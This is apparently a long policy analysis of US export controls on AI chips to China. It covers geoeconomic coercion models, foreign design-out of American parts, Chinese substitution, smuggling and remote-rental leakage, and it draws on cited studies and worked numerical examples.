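Most of this advantage comes from size, since the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy. The balance of trade between two countries explained almost nothing. These results support the view that Washington can withstand a trade conflict better than its partners can, but they are less informative about chip controls. The simulations cut nearly all trade between two countries, hold prices fixed and let buyers replace only some of what they lose. They therefore estimate short-run damage, before companies have redesigned products or built new factories.

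### Coercing the companies in between

When the United States denies China chips, it is carrying out a punishment, whereas it only threatens to cut TSMC off from American software and machines if TSMC disobeys. A successful threat does little harm to the country that makes it, because the country doesn't have to carry it out. The United States mostly isn't seeking concessions from China, so economic theories of coercion describe its dealings with foreign chipmakers better than its dealings with China.

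*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models such threats. A powerful country, the "hegemon", has no legal authority over a foreign company but can get the company's suppliers to stop serving it. The company decides whether to obey by comparing the cost of the hegemon's demand with the value of what it would lose by refusing. The largest cost the company would accept is the hegemon's "Micro-Power" over it.

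The hegemon gains most by making joint threats, in which a company that disobeys one demand loses several relationships at once. Suppose a foundry earns $5 billion a year from Chinese customers. Losing American design software would cost it $3 billion, and losing American machines and parts would cost it $4 billion. The foundry would ignore either threat alone, but the two together would cost it $7 billion, so it would drop its Chinese customers. These numbers assume that the foundry can partly replace each input. If losing the software alone would stop production, threatening to withhold the machines as well would add nothing, though it would keep the threat effective if someone later developed alternative software.

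An input gives its home government the most power over foreign companies when many of them use it, gain a lot from it and have few good substitutes. American design software and several kinds of American chipmaking machine meet these conditions, although their suppliers earn only a small part of a chip's price. By the same reasoning, Nvidia's large margin gives Washington little power over TSMC. That power depends on how much TSMC would lose if Nvidia's orders went elsewhere, and few other foundries could take them.

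A threat also has to be credible. Cutting TSMC off from American machines would soon stop production of Nvidia's chips, so TSMC might doubt that Washington would do it. Clayton and colleagues point out that a government that deals with many companies has a reputation to protect, because others will notice if it backs down. Washington can also use smaller punishments, such as Seagate's $300 million penalty. A fine hurts the offender without shutting down a factory that American companies need.

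The hegemon can often threaten either companies or their government. To keep advanced lithography machines out of China, for instance, Washington could pressure ASML itself or ask the Dutch government to restrict it. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares the two strategies in a country with two industries, where the hegemon wants companies to give up a rival's technology.

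This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the model. The first industry depends completely on an American input, earns $6 million from it, and does not use the rival technology. The second industry earns $3 million from the American input. It also earns $8 million from the rival technology if all its companies use it fully, but only at a rate of $5 million once they begin to cut back, because the technology works better when more companies use it.

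If Washington threatens the companies one by one, each treats the others' cutbacks as given. The threatened loss of $3 million is therefore only enough to make the second industry give up three-fifths of a technology now worth $5 million, and Washington cannot use the first industry's dependence to get rid of the rest. If it instead threatens to cut off the whole country, the government would give up the $8 million from the rival technology to avoid losing $9 million. Threatening the government is better if Washington cares enough about removing the technology entirely. If the second industry earned $6 million from the American input, pressure on its companies would be enough, and Washington would have more power left for other demands.

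The model assumes that a government can easily control its own companies and does nothing in advance to protect them. Both assumptions favour the hegemon. As the 2025 paper by Clayton and colleagues stresses, companies and governments that expect threats will look for other suppliers. Each supplier they find weakens later threats.

### When a control creates competitors

*A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) examines how an export control can help the country it is meant to hurt, drawing on Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. Japan dominated the supply of these materials, but the restrictions led Korean companies to buy from new suppliers.

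In the model, one company supplies an input to two manufacturers abroad. Two other companies could make a worse version, but only after an expensive upgrade. Before any control, the leading supplier keeps these potential competitors out by offering the manufacturers a better deal. The manufacturers can still negotiate a lower price by threatening to switch to these competitors.

The leading supplier's government then forbids it to sell to one of the manufacturers. The supplier can no longer undercut its competitors for that manufacturer's orders, so one of them upgrades and takes them over. When the control ends, the new supplier has already paid for its upgrade and stays in the market. The original supplier loses its profits from the first manufacturer and some of its profits from the second, which can now bargain harder. In the extreme case where upgrades cost nothing, full competition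 would raise the manufacturer's profit to between four and nine times its earlier level.

All of this depends on the competitors' product being good enough for the manufacturer to use at a profit. If it isn't, the manufacturer produces nothing until the control ends. A longer control makes success less certain, because new suppliers have more time to earn back their investment. A large target can also pay for its suppliers' upgrades, which suits China, where the state supports chipmakers.

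Park concludes that a government must win over nearly all potential suppliers to make such a control work. It could persuade their governments to join the control, perhaps by paying them, or its own company could form partnerships with the suppliers. Each supplier that joins raises the reward for staying out, since a lone holdout would get all of the target's orders.

The model assumes that production costs nothing. Park finds that dropping this assumption could make the supplier's loss from a control either smaller or larger. A supplier with production costs and limited capacity can turn to other customers, so it loses less. But chipmaking becomes cheaper at large volumes, which normally protects the leader, and a control gives newcomers the orders they need to reach those volumes.

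Park measures success mainly by profits and market share. A government that wants to keep computing power from a rival might accept a permanent loss of sales to delay that rival by several years. The chips that the American controls mainly target are also much harder to copy than most industrial materials, so the delay could be long. The Japanese case is therefore better evidence that controls encourage new suppliers than of how quickly new suppliers of advanced chips would appear.

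Replacement eventually reduces both the benefit and the cost of denying a chip. If the target country can replace 80% of the computing power, denying a $30,000 American-designed chip is worthwhile only if D exceeds $120,000. Once Chinese buyers have settled on other suppliers, the control does little good, but keeping it also costs little. Lifting it would recover only part of the $24,000 per chip, since most of the lost sales would not return.

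## How firms and China replace American inputs

A company outside the United States can remove the American inputs from its product so that it no longer needs an American licence to sell to China. Fewer products then fall under American controls. China can also build its own versions of what it can no longer buy, so that the controls deprive it of less even though they still cover the same products. A quicker option for Chinese buyers is to buy more from foreign suppliers that already compete with American ones.

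### All or nothing under a zero threshold

Suppose a Korean toolmaker sells a machine to China for $10 million. The machine contains ten controlled American parts worth $270,000 each, so its American share is 27%. The company could replace nine of the parts by spending $1 million on redesign and testing for each. The tenth has no close substitute and would cost $15 million to replace.

Under the ordinary 25% threshold, replacing one easy part lowers the American share to 24.3% and takes the machine outside the EAR. Under a zero threshold, even one American part keeps the whole machine under American law, so the company has to replace all ten, at a cost of $24 million, or leave the machine as it is. It replaces them if unlicensed sales to China would earn it $40 million, but not if they would earn it $12 million.

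A zero threshold therefore strengthens the motive to remove American content, even for a manufacturer with a 5% share that had no reason to act before. But removing only some of it doesn't help, because the product stays under the controls until all of it is gone. If every American part has a substitute and China is a big customer, American suppliers can lose the whole order. If one part can't be replaced, the manufacturer has no such motive to replace the others, which protects their suppliers' sales.

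In practice, the zero threshold often covers fewer products than its name suggests. For some powerful computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it only if they contain controlled American semiconductors other than memory circuits. A computer maker can then avoid the threshold by replacing only its American processors and keeping its American memory.

American chip companies also worried about partial removal. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) opposed extending the EAR to ordinary commercial goods with 10% American content, which BIS was reportedly considering, and preferred a narrow change to the FDPR. A manufacturer whose product had 12% American content would need to replace only a few American components to fall below the threshold, and would naturally start with those easiest to buy elsewhere.

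Because of the one-chip clause of December 2024, removing American parts is no longer enough to free chipmaking equipment from the controls. The Korean company would also have to find control chips from a factory that uses no essential American tools, and hardly any such factories exist. Toolmakers in the Netherlands and the other exempt countries have less reason to make these changes.

American toolmakers had also kept selling by making their machines abroad. Bits&Chips' *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* cites a CSIS analysis of this practice and reports that the December 2024 rule affected these companies too.

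### Satellites without American parts

Satellites are the best-known case of foreign companies designing American parts out of a product. In 1998 Congress reclassified satellites and their components as weapons, after allegations that American companies had given China information useful to its missile programme. The State Department took over licensing in March 1999 (Los Angeles Times, 2000). Satellites then came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which have no minimum threshold for American content, so one American part could subject a European satellite to American rules.

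In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" satellite. Its market share went from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. American manufacturers lost ground over the same years on every available measure:

| Measure | Earlier American share | Later American share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
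| World satellite manufacturing | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| Satellite exports | about 70% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

The contract figures come from Via Satellite (2000) and the manufacturing figures from a study discussed in CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*. The head of the Aerospace Industries Association gave Congress the export figures, which SatNews (2009) reported. Her association represented the companies that wanted looser rules.

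There is dispute over how much of the decline the rules caused. The Congressional Research Service (2012) concluded that they limited American sales abroad and encouraged foreign rivals. But the telecommunications industry, the main commercial customer, slumped at about the same time, and world revenue from satellite manufacturing had already fallen from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. Because a slump reduces everyone's sales, it explains lower American revenue better than a lower American share, though it could explain both if American companies relied more than their foreign rivals on the customers that stopped ordering.

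The timing also makes it unlikely that ITAR-free satellites caused the first drop, since Alcatel had barely begun to offer them in 2000. Licensing delays are a more plausible cause, though seven months of orders for very expensive satellites is a small sample. Alcatel later gained about ten percentage points, less than half of the 22 points that American manufacturers lost. Even if Alcatel's whole gain came from removing American parts, most of the American decline would need another explanation.

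Congress eventually allowed the rules to be relaxed, but the Satellite Industry Association's *Export Control Reform* lists many items that stayed restricted, including electric propulsion and star trackers, and still warns about competition from ITAR-free components.

The satellite case shows that a zero threshold can lead a capable foreign company to remove all American parts. It is a weaker guide to AI chips, because Alcatel only had to change what went into the satellite. TSMC would also have to change the machines in its foundry and the software its customers use, and an Nvidia chip would still be an American design.

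### Buying from other foreign suppliers

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) measures how trade with China changed after four rounds of American controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. The three economists work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They used data on monthly exports of 32 product types from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024.

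Their method compares the change in a controlled product's exports to China with changes in exports of the same product to other countries and of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. This removes the effects of a worldwide boom in one product or a general rise in Chinese demand, but not of a rise in Chinese demand specific to the controlled products.

After the controls, exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the six economies other than the United States were 66.2% higher than the comparison predicted, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the EU, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan, while Taiwan's equipment exports fell by 37.7%. A stricter test, which allows for changes in Chinese demand for broad groups of products, puts the overall increase at about 37%. That is still large, but the difference suggests that part of the 66.2% reflects China's own investment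 plans.

The Republic of Agora (2024) argues that the controls are causing Chinese chipmakers to "design out" American toolmakers. Bonnet and colleagues find only partial support for this. American toolmakers lost market share in China, but their exports there did not fall by a statistically significant amount. China was buying so many machines that other suppliers could sell more without American sales collapsing. Trade statistics record where a machine was made, not who owns the factory, so some of Singapore's exports may have come from factories owned by American companies.

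Chinese companies were also buying early. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own equipment controls during 2023, which gave buyers who expected them a reason to stock up. The increase became clear only about eight months after each control and then persisted, which could reflect either lasting new relationships or a long rush to buy. The data end before the December 2024 rule, so they can't show whether its one-chip clause stopped the switch.

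The results for chips are quite different. American exports to China fell by 21.6%, though this estimate is only weakly significant, and Taiwan's fell by 25.8%. The other economies together sold China no more chips than expected. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of about 4% would have caused the same American decline if a 1% rise in price cut sales by 5%. The 4% figure would be a misleading description of the controls on AI chips, because the trade categories combine a few banned processors with many ordinary chips that anyone could still sell. A complete halt in sales of the banned processors would appear as a modest fall in the total.

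Studies of individual companies find mixed effects on non-American suppliers. In *The Collateral Damage of US Export Control Regulations on Japanese Suppliers’ Exports to China*, Hayakawa and Ito compared Huawei's main Japanese suppliers with other Japanese companies in the same industries from 2016 to 2021. The suppliers reduced their exports to China in 2020. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) find that non-American suppliers of Chinese firms on US export control lists had higher revenue after the firms were listed, especially suppliers from countries allied with the United States.

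The difference probably comes from the law. The Huawei rule could cover the Japanese suppliers' own products, whereas foreign suppliers of most other listed firms could still sell them goods with little American content. If so, foreign companies replace American suppliers where American law allows it and mostly hold back otherwise. The law doesn't allow it for AI chips, since it covers nearly every leading foundry.

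Some foreign companies responded by leaving China. Deseatnicov and Fukao (2024), in *U.S. Export Controls and the Restructuring of Global Values Chains*, studied Japanese-owned factories between 2017 and 2021. They expected the controls to raise production costs in China by reducing the variety of parts available there. They used 61 official American notices to count how often the US government had tightened the rules on each product, then used input-output tables to estimate the effect on each industry's costs. Their column *US Export Controls and the Restructuring of Global Value Chains* describes the method.

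A one-standard-deviation increase in this index, a typical difference between industries, was associated with a rise of up to 2.52 percentage points in the probability that a Japanese factory closed or left. The link was strongest in communications and electronics. These industries also had strong Chinese competitors, and the period includes the pandemic, so the controls may explain only part of the link. The data suggest that controls can drive foreign manufacturers out of China, which may leave more room for Chinese ones, but they end before the October 2022 chip controls and include no information about AI chips.

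### How Chinese companies respond

Crosignani and colleagues also matched 92 listed Chinese organisations with a database of customers and suppliers. After being listed, these firms ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed more with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly, so they seem to have replaced the American suppliers quickly. But the count doesn't measure the quality of the replacements. A firm that replaces Nvidia with a Chinese designer still has one chip supplier, even if the new chips are much slower.

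The best evidence on invention comes from an older rule. In 2007 BIS began to require licences for a range of goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. BIS's draft list covered 77 types of product, but after comments from industry the agency dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

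The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value, and their imports of these goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms increased research and development (R&D) spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Private firms accounted for most of the response. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%.

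Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded even more sharply. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, though from almost nothing. The increase was about 0.07 applications per supplier per year, from roughly one application for every fifty firms to one for every eleven. To identify these suppliers, Liu and colleagues had to use tax records from 2014 and assume that the same companies had been suppliers before 2007.

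The comparison is clever, but the products were not chosen at random. BIS kept those with the clearest military use and considered whether China could get them from other countries. Beijing may already have been supporting work on those same products. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar one from the comparison group, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Several of the patent results also lost significance in another test, which needed a smaller sample.

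Patents are also a long way from a working substitute. The study also finds an increase in granted patents, which makes simple copying a less likely explanation, but it does not establish whether the research raised productivity or closed a technological gap. The 2007 rule covered dozens of industrial products, many of which a good engineering company might be able to make by itself. To replace an Nvidia chip, China needs a designer, a foundry, memory makers and toolmakers to all succeed together. The study supports the claim that controls make Chinese companies try harder, but it offers little evidence on how soon they will succeed with AI chips.

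### What China can make

China's output of finished AI chips depends on its scarcest input. In outline:

finished chips = the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

A foundry's yield is the share of its dies that work. Suppose a Chinese foundry sets aside 20,000 wafers a year for AI chips, each wafer holds 60 dies and each chip needs two. At a yield of 30%, the foundry gets 360,000 working dies, enough for 180,000 chips. Doubling the yield to 60% would give it enough for 360,000 chips. But if China can obtain memory for only 150,000 chips, it can finish only 150,000 at either yield. A new factory or a higher yield at the Chinese foundry SMIC therefore may not increase China's output of AI chips unless the memory supply grows too.

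Estimates of actual output are scarce and uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls, and his estimate is now a year and a half old. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips, due in 2026, would use its own HBM. If it can make that memory in quantity, it will remove one of the tightest limits on Chinese production.

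*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, judged that China still could not reliably produce lithography machines, HBM or advanced design (EDA) software. It also said that the Ascend chips had slower memory, weaker connections between chips and less mature software than their American rivals. Weak connections matter because training a large model uses thousands of chips linked together, and each sits idle part of the time until data arrives from the others.

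Broader statistics give a mixed picture of China's progress. Bonnet and colleagues, using data from the research firm TechInsights, report that China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023. Yet Chinese companies earned only 4.5% of the world's chip revenue in 2024, or $28.4 billion, according to industry figures in ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*. Production in China includes foreign-owned factories, and much of it is cheap chips made with older processes. Neither figure isolates the advanced processes that AI chips need, so China could make many more chips overall and still be short of AI chips.

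China's dependence is easiest to see in chipmaking equipment. It exported very little of this equipment in 2023, and its imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. China would hardly have needed to buy so many machines if its own were good. But the purchases also make later replacement easier, because engineers in Chinese factories can now use the imported machines to make chips and test Chinese tools alongside them.

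### Did the controls cause the drive for self-reliance?

FDD argues that Beijing decided to build its own chip industry years before the American controls, in reply to critics who say the controls pushed China into it. China set up its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. In 2015 it published *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan that called for advances in chip design and packaging. American controls aimed at Chinese semiconductors took shape only after 2019.

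The dates are right, and the 2023 increase in Chinese production supports FDD's case. A chip factory takes years to plan and build, so work on most of the plants that opened in 2023 must have begun before the October 2022 controls. The first phase of China's Big Fund came to about $20 billion, and a second phase of $28 billion began in 2019.

But an early start doesn't settle whether the controls sped up the drive. The two sides of a debate published by CSIS, *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, nearly agree on this. Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed paper, fears that controls are making China cut its ties more quickly, but says there is hardly any evidence on the size of the effect. Navin Girishankar and Matthew Borman, who defend the controls, accept that controls encourage China to innovate around them, but argue that China would have advanced faster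 still if it had been able to buy everything.

Critics' best argument rests on the results of China's self-sufficiency drive before the controls. *Made in China 2025* set a target for Chinese-made chips to supply 70% of the home market by 2025. In 2024 Chinese companies' worldwide chip sales equalled only 19% of China's spending on chips, so their share of the home market was at most 19%. The government could pay for factories, but it couldn't easily persuade a Chinese phone maker or foundry to give up a better American product. The controls pushed these companies to switch by making American products unavailable or their supply unreliable. Domestic suppliers then gained customers, and through them the experience they had lacked.

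The 2007 study is consistent with this explanation. Its data end in 2013, so the Big Fund cannot account for the increase in patents, and the response came mainly from private firms. But in 2026 Beijing held back American H200 chips even though Washington had licensed them. China's government now evidently wants replacement whether or not the controls continue, so lifting them would not restore the old dependence. This doesn't show what Beijing would have done without the controls, because years of them had given it good reason to distrust American supplies.

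FDD goes further and claims that lifting the controls would speed up replacement, since Chinese firms would stockpile American chips and learn from them. That could happen with chipmaking machines, which help their owners make more chips, but the claim is less convincing for finished AI chips. A Chinese laboratory that buys an Nvidia chip doesn't buy one from Huawei, and studying the chip doesn't give China a foundry that can make it.

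Most likely, Beijing started the drive to replace American inputs, and the controls strengthened it but slowed its hardest steps. Controls probably speed up replacement most where Chinese suppliers had a usable product but lacked customers, as in the simpler kinds of chipmaking equipment. They probably slow it where China lacks the machines to make a usable product, as with the most advanced chips.

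### What American suppliers lose

American companies also lose sales when Chinese customers replace their products. Crosignani and colleagues studied 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS listed a Chinese customer of an American company, and examined share prices around each one. The 156 suppliers lost an average of 2.5% of their market value, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. That averaged $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in total. Over the next three years, their revenue was 8.6% lower than that of similar companies that also exported to China, and they employed 7.1% fewer people. Their investment did not clearly change.

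The suppliers also became cautious towards Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships and formed at least 60% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared resale to a listed firm, or further controls. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers made up for the loss with customers elsewhere. These results cover many kinds of company over more than a decade, and they probably overstate the loss for an AI chip designer that has other buyers waiting.

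ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants controls kept to a minimum, projects that if American chip companies lost the Chinese market completely, they would lose about $77 billion in revenue in the first year, equal to 24% of their worldwide revenue in 2024. Their R&D spending would fall by about $14 billion. ITIF describes the actual controls as much more limited, and these figures do not estimate what those controls have cost.

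The model calculates the $13.6 billion fall in R&D by multiplying $76.7 billion in lost sales by 17.7%, the share of revenue that American chip companies spend on R&D. It assumes that this share stays the same and that the companies find no other buyers for the chips. If they could sell half of the chips elsewhere, R&D would fall by about $7 billion. A company might also protect its research by cutting dividends or other spending, much as the suppliers in the New York Fed study kept up their investment while reducing their workforce.

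ITIF then divides the lost sales among other countries according to their present market shares. South Korean companies gain $21 billion, European ones $15 billion and Chinese ones only $9 billion. ITIF assumes here that Washington doesn't use the FDPR, so a Korean or Taiwanese company can freely sell China what an American one cannot. That assumption is false for advanced AI chips. With the FDPR in force, foreign companies would gain less, and more of the lost sales would either go to Chinese companies or not happen at all. ITIF's $9 billion estimate for Chinese chipmakers could therefore be too low, particularly since Beijing encourages Chinese companies to buy from them.

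## Chips and rented computing that reach China despite the rules

Chinese companies don't have to wait for substitutes if they can still get the controlled chips. Leakage means that these chips, or the use of them, reach China despite the rules. Chinese companies order chips from a foreign foundry through an intermediary, buy chips that dealers divert through a third country, buy them through a foreign subsidiary, or rent them in a foreign data centre. Smuggling has always been illegal and has left court records. There is much less evidence about renting because it looked legal until November 2026, but it may provide more computing power than smuggling.

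### Orders placed through an intermediary

A foundry knows who orders chips but not always who will end up with them. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made, although American law had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a similar die. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

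Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Two million dies would be enough for a million Ascend 910C chips, which need two each. That is five times the number of advanced AI chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. CSIS gave no calculation or range, so the margin of error is unknown.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which covers processors made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process. A foundry or packaging firm must presume that such a chip is a controlled data-centre chip, whatever the customer says it is for. The presumption does not apply to "authorized" designers, which are those BIS has approved and those from trusted countries that meet certain conditions. For other designers, the foundry or an approved packaging firm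 could overcome the presumption by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. Engineers can estimate the number from the size of the die and the process used, so a designer gains little by lying about the chip's purpose.

The November 2026 rule makes this harder for designers based in China or with a parent there, and for those from other listed countries. According to a National Law Review summary, foundries and packaging firms lose two ways of overcoming the presumption for these customers, so the designer must generally be approved or authorized. Foundries also need a licence to ship a controlled AI chip for any other designer, whatever its destination. Chinese designers of phone processors may also find it harder to use foreign foundries, because the presumption depends on the manufacturing process. Israeli designers cannot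 become authorized either, so those without BIS approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight.

### Diversion through third countries

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described smuggling on a commercial scale. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* counts about six American cases. In 2025 investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly disguised $160 million in chip shipments bound for Hong Kong and mainland China. The Justice Department has also charged employees of the American server maker Super Micro with illegally routing $510 million in servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million.

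Those three cases add up to $710 million, which would buy about 20,000 chips at $35,000 each. Estimates of total smuggling are much higher. Researchers usually state them in H100-equivalents (H100e), which they calculate by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, but Epoch AI thinks the true total is probably higher because a lot of smuggling goes undetected. The documented figure is based on evidence of diverted or missing chips rather than on convictions, and the three court cases above would account for only a small part of it.

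Other methods give smaller numbers, mostly because they cover less. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock offered an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied around 100,000 H100s in total in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two dealers may advertise the same chips. For all of 2024, CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, a range that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

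In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese importers have less reason to hide a purchase, since Chinese law doesn't forbid it. The $3.2 billion gap is enough to buy about 80,000 chips at $40,000 each, though some of it could come from ordinary servers or from differences in how the two countries record a shipment's origin and value. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times used sales contracts and company documents to find $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. All of these are partial counts of the same trade, so adding them to Epoch AI's total would count many chips twice.

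Sales figures can also mislead about where chips are used. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 statistics, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the difference is legal trade in which companies place orders from Singapore and the chips go straight to other countries.

The US government chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for the new licence requirement of November 2026 because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. The United Arab Emirates now also faces a licence requirement, except for deals among preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion.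 *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and Entity List designations among the possible penalties. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia went further than the rule and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but not Brazil.

### The Megaspeed allegations

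Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia, is at the centre of the largest current investigation. It joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023 and named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of its main partners. Its Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records reported by The New York Times and cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. Buying on this scale is legal in itself but was unusual for such a small, little-known company.

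American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion that it helped divert chips to China. According to GZERO Media, some of its servers allegedly ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy* reports Bloomberg's allegation that Megaspeed also rented computing capacity to Alibaba. Renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia would differ from smuggling them, and many lawyers would have considered such rentals legal at the time.

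Nvidia says that it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November. Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told American officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. An error of that size would undermine an inspection, because inspectors can't tell that chips are missing if they don't know how many there should be.

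Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. It says BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia inspected its sites and found no evidence of violations. It has also threatened to sue Bloomberg. NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties* notes that nobody has independently verified the allegations. In November 2026 the company hired an American law firm to count all its chips and check its compliance, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singapore's police are still investigating.

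Washington has since put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, which requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had by then reinstated as chief executive, told the Senate on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, but that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia and the Justice Department are still looking into the possibility.

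### Purchases by foreign subsidiaries

The October 2022 controls depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy chips that its parent could not import. The October 2023 rule closed this gap, but the Entity List had a similar one. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries, one of them in Taiwan, until March 2025.

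There is no good public estimate of how many chips foreign subsidiaries bought. Purchases before October 2023 were often legal and appear in trade statistics as ordinary sales to Singapore or Malaysia. Later purchases would appear in the smuggling estimates if investigators found them.

BIS caused fresh confusion in May 2025 when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, because that rule had repeated parts of earlier guidance. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts still applied. In mid-2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the older requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries remained in effect. The guidance added no new control but made it harder for sellers to claim ignorance.

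A company can still disguise its Chinese ownership by selling a subsidiary to friendly investors or moving its headquarters. Under the November 2026 rule, chip sellers are therefore expected to obtain evidence of who owns or controls a data centre's customers. This evidence is hard to get when the owner is a private fund or a chain of holding companies.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia and download it without bringing any chips into China. A National Law Review article describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

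The amount of computing that China rents is the least certain number in the debate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. It gets that figure by subtracting chips that went to China, to companies that don't sell cloud services and to the leading American AI laboratories. China could have rented at most those 9 million, and certainly rented far less, because the rest of the world uses the same data centres.

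The new rule limits how much computing power a foreign data centre may provide to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Anyone who knows that a data centre will exceed the limit needs a licence to send chips there. The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, added up across all the chips these customers can use. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, or four racks of 72 B300s each.

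Data centres that share work as a single system count as one under the limit. Sellers must ask a data centre's operator how it checks its own customers. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. BIS will consider licence applications case by case. The exemption for recommendation systems applies only if the supplier notifies BIS.

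BIS also announced a new reading of its October 2023 rule, which requires a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. In its view those words have always covered a data centre where one such company uses more than half of the computing power. The two tests can give different results:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s one Chinese company rents | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half? | Licence needed? |
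|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes | Yes, under the 2023 rule as BIS reads it |
| 5,000 | 900 | Yes | No | Yes, under the 2026 rule |
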